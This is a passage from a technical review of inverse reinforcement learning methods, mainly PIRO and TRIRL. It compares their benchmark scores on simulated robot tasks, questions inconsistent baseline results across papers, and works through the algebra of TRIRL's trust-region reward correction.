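The benchmark has five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a four-legged robot in three mazes, and a robot hand that manipulates a pen (AdroitHandPen). Each method learned from one expert trajectory, except on the pen task, where it had ten. The scores are true returns averaged over five runs.

| Task | Expert | PIRO | ML-IRL | IQ-Learn | Best adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
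| Ant | 5,926 | 5,967 | 5,383 | 3,590 | 2,801 (HyPE) |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 5,955 | 5,573 | 1,848 | 718 (HyPE) |
| Walker | 5,525 | 5,644 | 4,795 | 3,023 | 4,158 (GAIL) |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,362 | 3,316 | 3,425 | 3,536 (GAIL) |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 12,587 | 11,873 | 3,826 | 9,645 (Discriminator-Actor-Critic) |
| AntMaze, small | 35.6 | 25.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 11.9 (HyPE) |
| AntMaze, medium | 26.9 | 9.4 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 (moment matching) |
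| AntMaze, large | 11.5 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.4 (AIRL) |
| AdroitHandPen | 1,063 | 254 | −251 | −752 | −9 (GAIL) |

HyPE is an adversarial method that also trains its policy on expert data. PIRO had the highest score on every task except Hopper. Its lead over ML-IRL was modest on the first five tasks and very large in the mazes. An iteration of PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds, compared with 93 to 166 for ML-IRL, 7 to 57 for IQ-Learn and 3 to 14 for GAIL. The similar times for PIRO and ML-IRL are consistent with both making one reward step per round.

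Chen and colleagues treat these scores as evidence of reward recovery as well as imitation, but the scores come from policies trained alongside the reward. More direct evidence comes from a 7 × 7 grid, where the learned state-only reward closely resembled the true one. They also added wind to LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, and retrained an agent there on a learned reward. They show example landings, including some failures, but give no scores.

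PIRO's acknowledged limitations are that its overall stability depends on a stable policy optimiser, particularly in high-dimensional tasks, and that it needs new samples from the current policy, which may be a drawback where they are hard to collect.

### The same baselines in different papers

The most surprising low scores are those of the state-matching method f-IRL, which had come close to ML-IRL in the 2022 experiments by Zeng and colleagues. In the following comparison, percentages are relative to the expert in the same paper, and the 2022 ML-IRL scores are for the state-action reward.

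| Method and task | Zeng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| f-IRL, Ant | 4,572 (77%) | 980 (17%) |
| f-IRL, Walker | 4,464 (84%) | 244 (4%) |
| f-IRL, Half-Cheetah | 4,376 (86%) | −1 (0%) |
| GAIL, Walker | 1,113 (21%) | 4,158 (75%) |
| GAIL, Humanoid | 3,016 (56%) | 508 (9%) |
| ML-IRL, Ant | 4,984 (84%) | 5,383 (91%) |
| ML-IRL, Walker | 4,505 (84%) | 4,795 (87%) |

f-IRL appears reliable and GAIL unreliable in the first set of Walker scores, but the second set suggests the opposite. Differences this large make it hard to attribute a low score to the algorithm itself.

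The theory in the same paper makes f-IRL's collapse harder to explain. Chen and colleagues argue that for state-only rewards, a basic form of f-IRL follows the likelihood gradient up to a constant factor. In the running example, that factor is 0.9. If f-IRL and ML-IRL optimize nearly the same objective, the fivefold difference on Ant probably comes from the implementation, the settings or the data rather than an inherent instability. The score of about zero on Half-Cheetah also suggests that f-IRL never started learning, which is a different failure from learning and then becoming unstable.

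Chen and colleagues kept the original hyperparameters but standardised batch sizes and training steps to give every method the same amount of computation. Settings tuned for one batch size can fail at another. They also used version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks, and a new version can change the observations or the rules for ending an episode. Version conflicts kept three of their baselines from running on some tasks, so the others could plausibly have had incompatibilities that didn't stop them from running. They say they used the same MuJoCo demonstrations as the earlier papers, and the Ant experts' scores agree, but their Half-Cheetah expert scored 12,266, compared with 5,098 in 2022.

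To support a claim about stability, a paper would need to reproduce each baseline's published score in its original setting, then change one condition at a time. It would also need to report the spread between seeds. Chen and colleagues list average scores without spreads and judge stability from learning curves. But a curve of returns can be smooth even while the reward drifts. In the running example, θ drifted while the learner went about 90% of the time.

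### A policy that is optimal for a smaller reward change

TRIRL, the method in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keeps each reward change small enough for the policy to adapt to, because the policy will not fully adapt to a large one.

The method seeks a policy with high entropy whose occupancy measure d_π is close to the expert's, d_E. A weight β on closeness balances the two aims, and as β grows, the solution approaches that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each round proposes a reward that lies a fraction κ of the way from the old one to a new target:

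r̃ = (1 − κ) r_old + κβ log(d_E/d_π)

In continuous tasks, the output of an adversarial-style discriminator supplies the logarithm. The policy then maximises reward r̃ plus entropy, minus η times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy. A larger multiplier η keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The trust region is the region of allowed policies around the old policy.

The key result follows from three observations. First, the divergence is the average of log π − log π_old, so the penalty adds η to the weight on entropy and η log π_old to the reward. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + η gives an ordinary maximum-entropy problem with the reward

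(r̃ + η log π_old)/(1 + η)

Second, if the old policy is optimal for the old reward, log π_old equals r_old + γE[V_old(s′)] − V_old(s). This is the old reward plus a shaping term, which does not affect the best policy. Third, without that term, the formula is a weighted average of r̃ and r_old, which simplifies to

r_new = (1 − κ′) r_old + κ′β log(d_E/d_π), where κ′ = κ/(1 + η)

The new policy is therefore globally optimal for r_new, the reward reached by taking a smaller step in the same direction. TRIRL stores r_new and discards r̃, so the next round starts with a reward and a policy that is optimal for it.

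The running example, now with rewards free to vary in every state, shows the effect of the correction. Let β = 1 and κ = 0.5, and start with zero reward and a learner that goes half the time. The logarithm is 0.59 at every step after a decision to go, including the decision itself, and −1.61 at every step after a decision to stop. Under the proposed reward r̃, an exact solver would therefore have log-odds of 10.99 and go 99.998% of the time. With η = 4, the penalised policy has log-odds of 10.99/5 = 2.20 and goes 90% of the time. The corrected step, κ′ = 0.1, produces a reward that gives an exact solver the same log-odds, whereas storing r̃ would have made the reward five times as large.

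Later rounds settle at 88% because β = 1 leaves some weight on entropy. A larger β brings the learner closer to 90% but also enlarges the proposed change. At β = 100, the same first policy requires η = 499, and κ′ falls to 0.001. With a fixed limit on the policy's movement, η and κ′ adjust automatically. This may explain why TRIRL's scores on three robots hardly changed as κ ranged from 0.01 to 0.99 and β from 10 to 100,000.

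The theorem about matched pairs holds for any η, but it does not show that every corrected step improves the objective. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the update points in an improving direction, which guarantees improvement only for small enough steps. With β = 1 in the example, convergence requires κ′ below 0.18. Without the trust region, the loop with κ = 0.5 and exact policies would diverge, much like the adversarial game whose classifier fits its data too completely. According to the paper, training may fail to converge if the trust region is too loose and take prohibitively long if it is too tight.

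### Value estimates inside the trust region

TRIRL avoids solving each new problem from scratch, but it still has to find the best policy within the trust region, which requires a value function. In a grid-world test with exact occupancy ratios and a value function computed by soft value iteration, TRIRL recovered the expert's policy, and the divergence from the expert fell steadily.

On robot tasks, TRIRL uses PPO with a critic and rollouts of 10 steps. At γ = 0.99, the first 10 steps carry less than 10% of the total discount weight, so the critic must supply most of the long-run value. When an episode ends, TRIRL uses the kind of closed-form formula that proved unstable in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. It multiplies the absorbing state's learned reward by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99.

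The correction automatically shrinks some errors. Suppose the old policy is optimal for a reward that differs from the stored one by e. By the same algebra, an exact policy update multiplies this mismatch by η/(1 + η). This matters at the start because TRIRL begins with a zero reward and a uniform policy, which is optimal for that reward only if the agent's actions do not affect how much choice it has later. In the variant with repeated decisions, the optimal policy for zero reward stays 83.5% of the time instead of 50%. The mismatch shrinks slowly when η is large. At η = 80, a tenfold reduction takes about 185 rounds.

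If the critic makes the same error in every round, however, such as the constant overestimate of 1.0 in the original example, the mismatch in the log-odds grows to 0.9 and stays there. If β is large, the learner goes 90% of the time, but an exact solver for the stored reward goes only 78.5% of the time, as in the nested method. The trust region accounts for a policy that the algorithm deliberately holds back, but it cannot distinguish such a policy from one that is wrong because of critic errors.

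The practical algorithm also treats η differently from the theorem. The simplest version sets η in advance and adds the divergence penalty to PPO's loss. The main version projects the policy into a trust region separately in each state. This gives many different multipliers, and the algorithm uses the largest to correct the reward. In states with a smaller multiplier, the policy can move farther than the corrected reward justifies. A third version uses a separate multiplier for each state. The proof does not cover this version because the proof depends on dividing the whole objective by one constant.

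The reward is a running combination of all past discriminators, and storing them all would take too much memory. TRIRL stores the most recent ones, usually 80 to 120, and approximates the older part with a single network. On Ant, TRIRL's training took 82 seconds per million steps with a buffer of 100 and 71 with a buffer of one, compared with 51 for GAIL.

### The 2.4-fold gain and the retraining test

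The researchers compared TRIRL with other methods in simulation, using five MuJoCo robots, a four-legged Unitree robot, and a Unitree humanoid that had to walk and run. They reimplemented most baselines, tuned every method separately for each task and used 20 seeds. The expert was a PPO agent that supplied 30 trajectories, except in the humanoid tasks, which used motion-capture data. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the expert. The aggregate score is the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results.

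| Method | Aggregate score |
|---|---|
| TRIRL, largest multiplier | 0.788 |
| TRIRL, fixed penalty | 0.629 |
| GAIL | 0.330 |
| LS-IQ | 0.180 |
| AIRL | 0.169 |
| AMP (another adversarial method) | 0.117 |
| NEAR | 0.099 |

The reported gain of 2.4 times is the ratio of TRIRL's 0.788 to GAIL's 0.330. This comparison leaves out Successor Feature Matching, a non-adversarial method that the researchers ran only on the five MuJoCo robots. Its scores there average 0.64, compared with 0.90 for TRIRL, so TRIRL scores about 1.4 times as high as the strongest baseline on those tasks.

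The low baseline scores again conflict with earlier papers. LS-IQ had matched or beaten its competitors in experiments by Al-Hafez and colleagues. Three of them also worked on TRIRL, so inexperience with the method is an unlikely explanation. The TRIRL team shortened LS-IQ's training time by tuning it for many parallel simulations, but reports that the slower original setup reached similar scores. NEAR and TRIRL have the same lead author, and TRIRL attributes NEAR's poor results to too few demonstrations.

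The ablations are stronger evidence than the ranking, because they change parts of one implementation. GAIL with the same policy projection performed poorly, and so did a version that kept the projection and the buffer of discriminators but left out the reward correction. A more cautious policy update alone therefore does not explain the gain. In another test on Ant, the researchers varied the number of discriminator updates per policy update from 0.1 to 20. TRIRL remained stable even with a nearly perfect discriminator, while GAIL's performance depended heavily on the ratio. In plots of all the individual Ant runs, TRIRL's returns rose almost steadily, while GAIL's fluctuated.

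The researchers also ran the retraining test on frozen rewards, with new PPO agents and a version of TRIRL whose reward is linear in learned features.

| Task | TRIRL, original training | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, original training | AIRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

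New agents trained on TRIRL's rewards came much closer to the original policies' scores than those trained on AIRL's. If the final policy were globally optimal for the stored reward, a well-trained new agent should have matched it, but on Ant the score fell by almost a third. PPO can solve Ant, since it reached a score of 1 when it trained the expert on the true reward. The drop could come from the critic, the discriminators, the fitted reward network or a retraining run that got stuck.

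Under changed dynamics, new agents trained on TRIRL's rewards scored 0.96 in a flipped maze and 0.89 on Ant with disabled legs, compared with 0.06 and 0.42 for AIRL. On Half-Cheetah, TRIRL scored 0.63 against a headwind but only 0.30 under Martian gravity.
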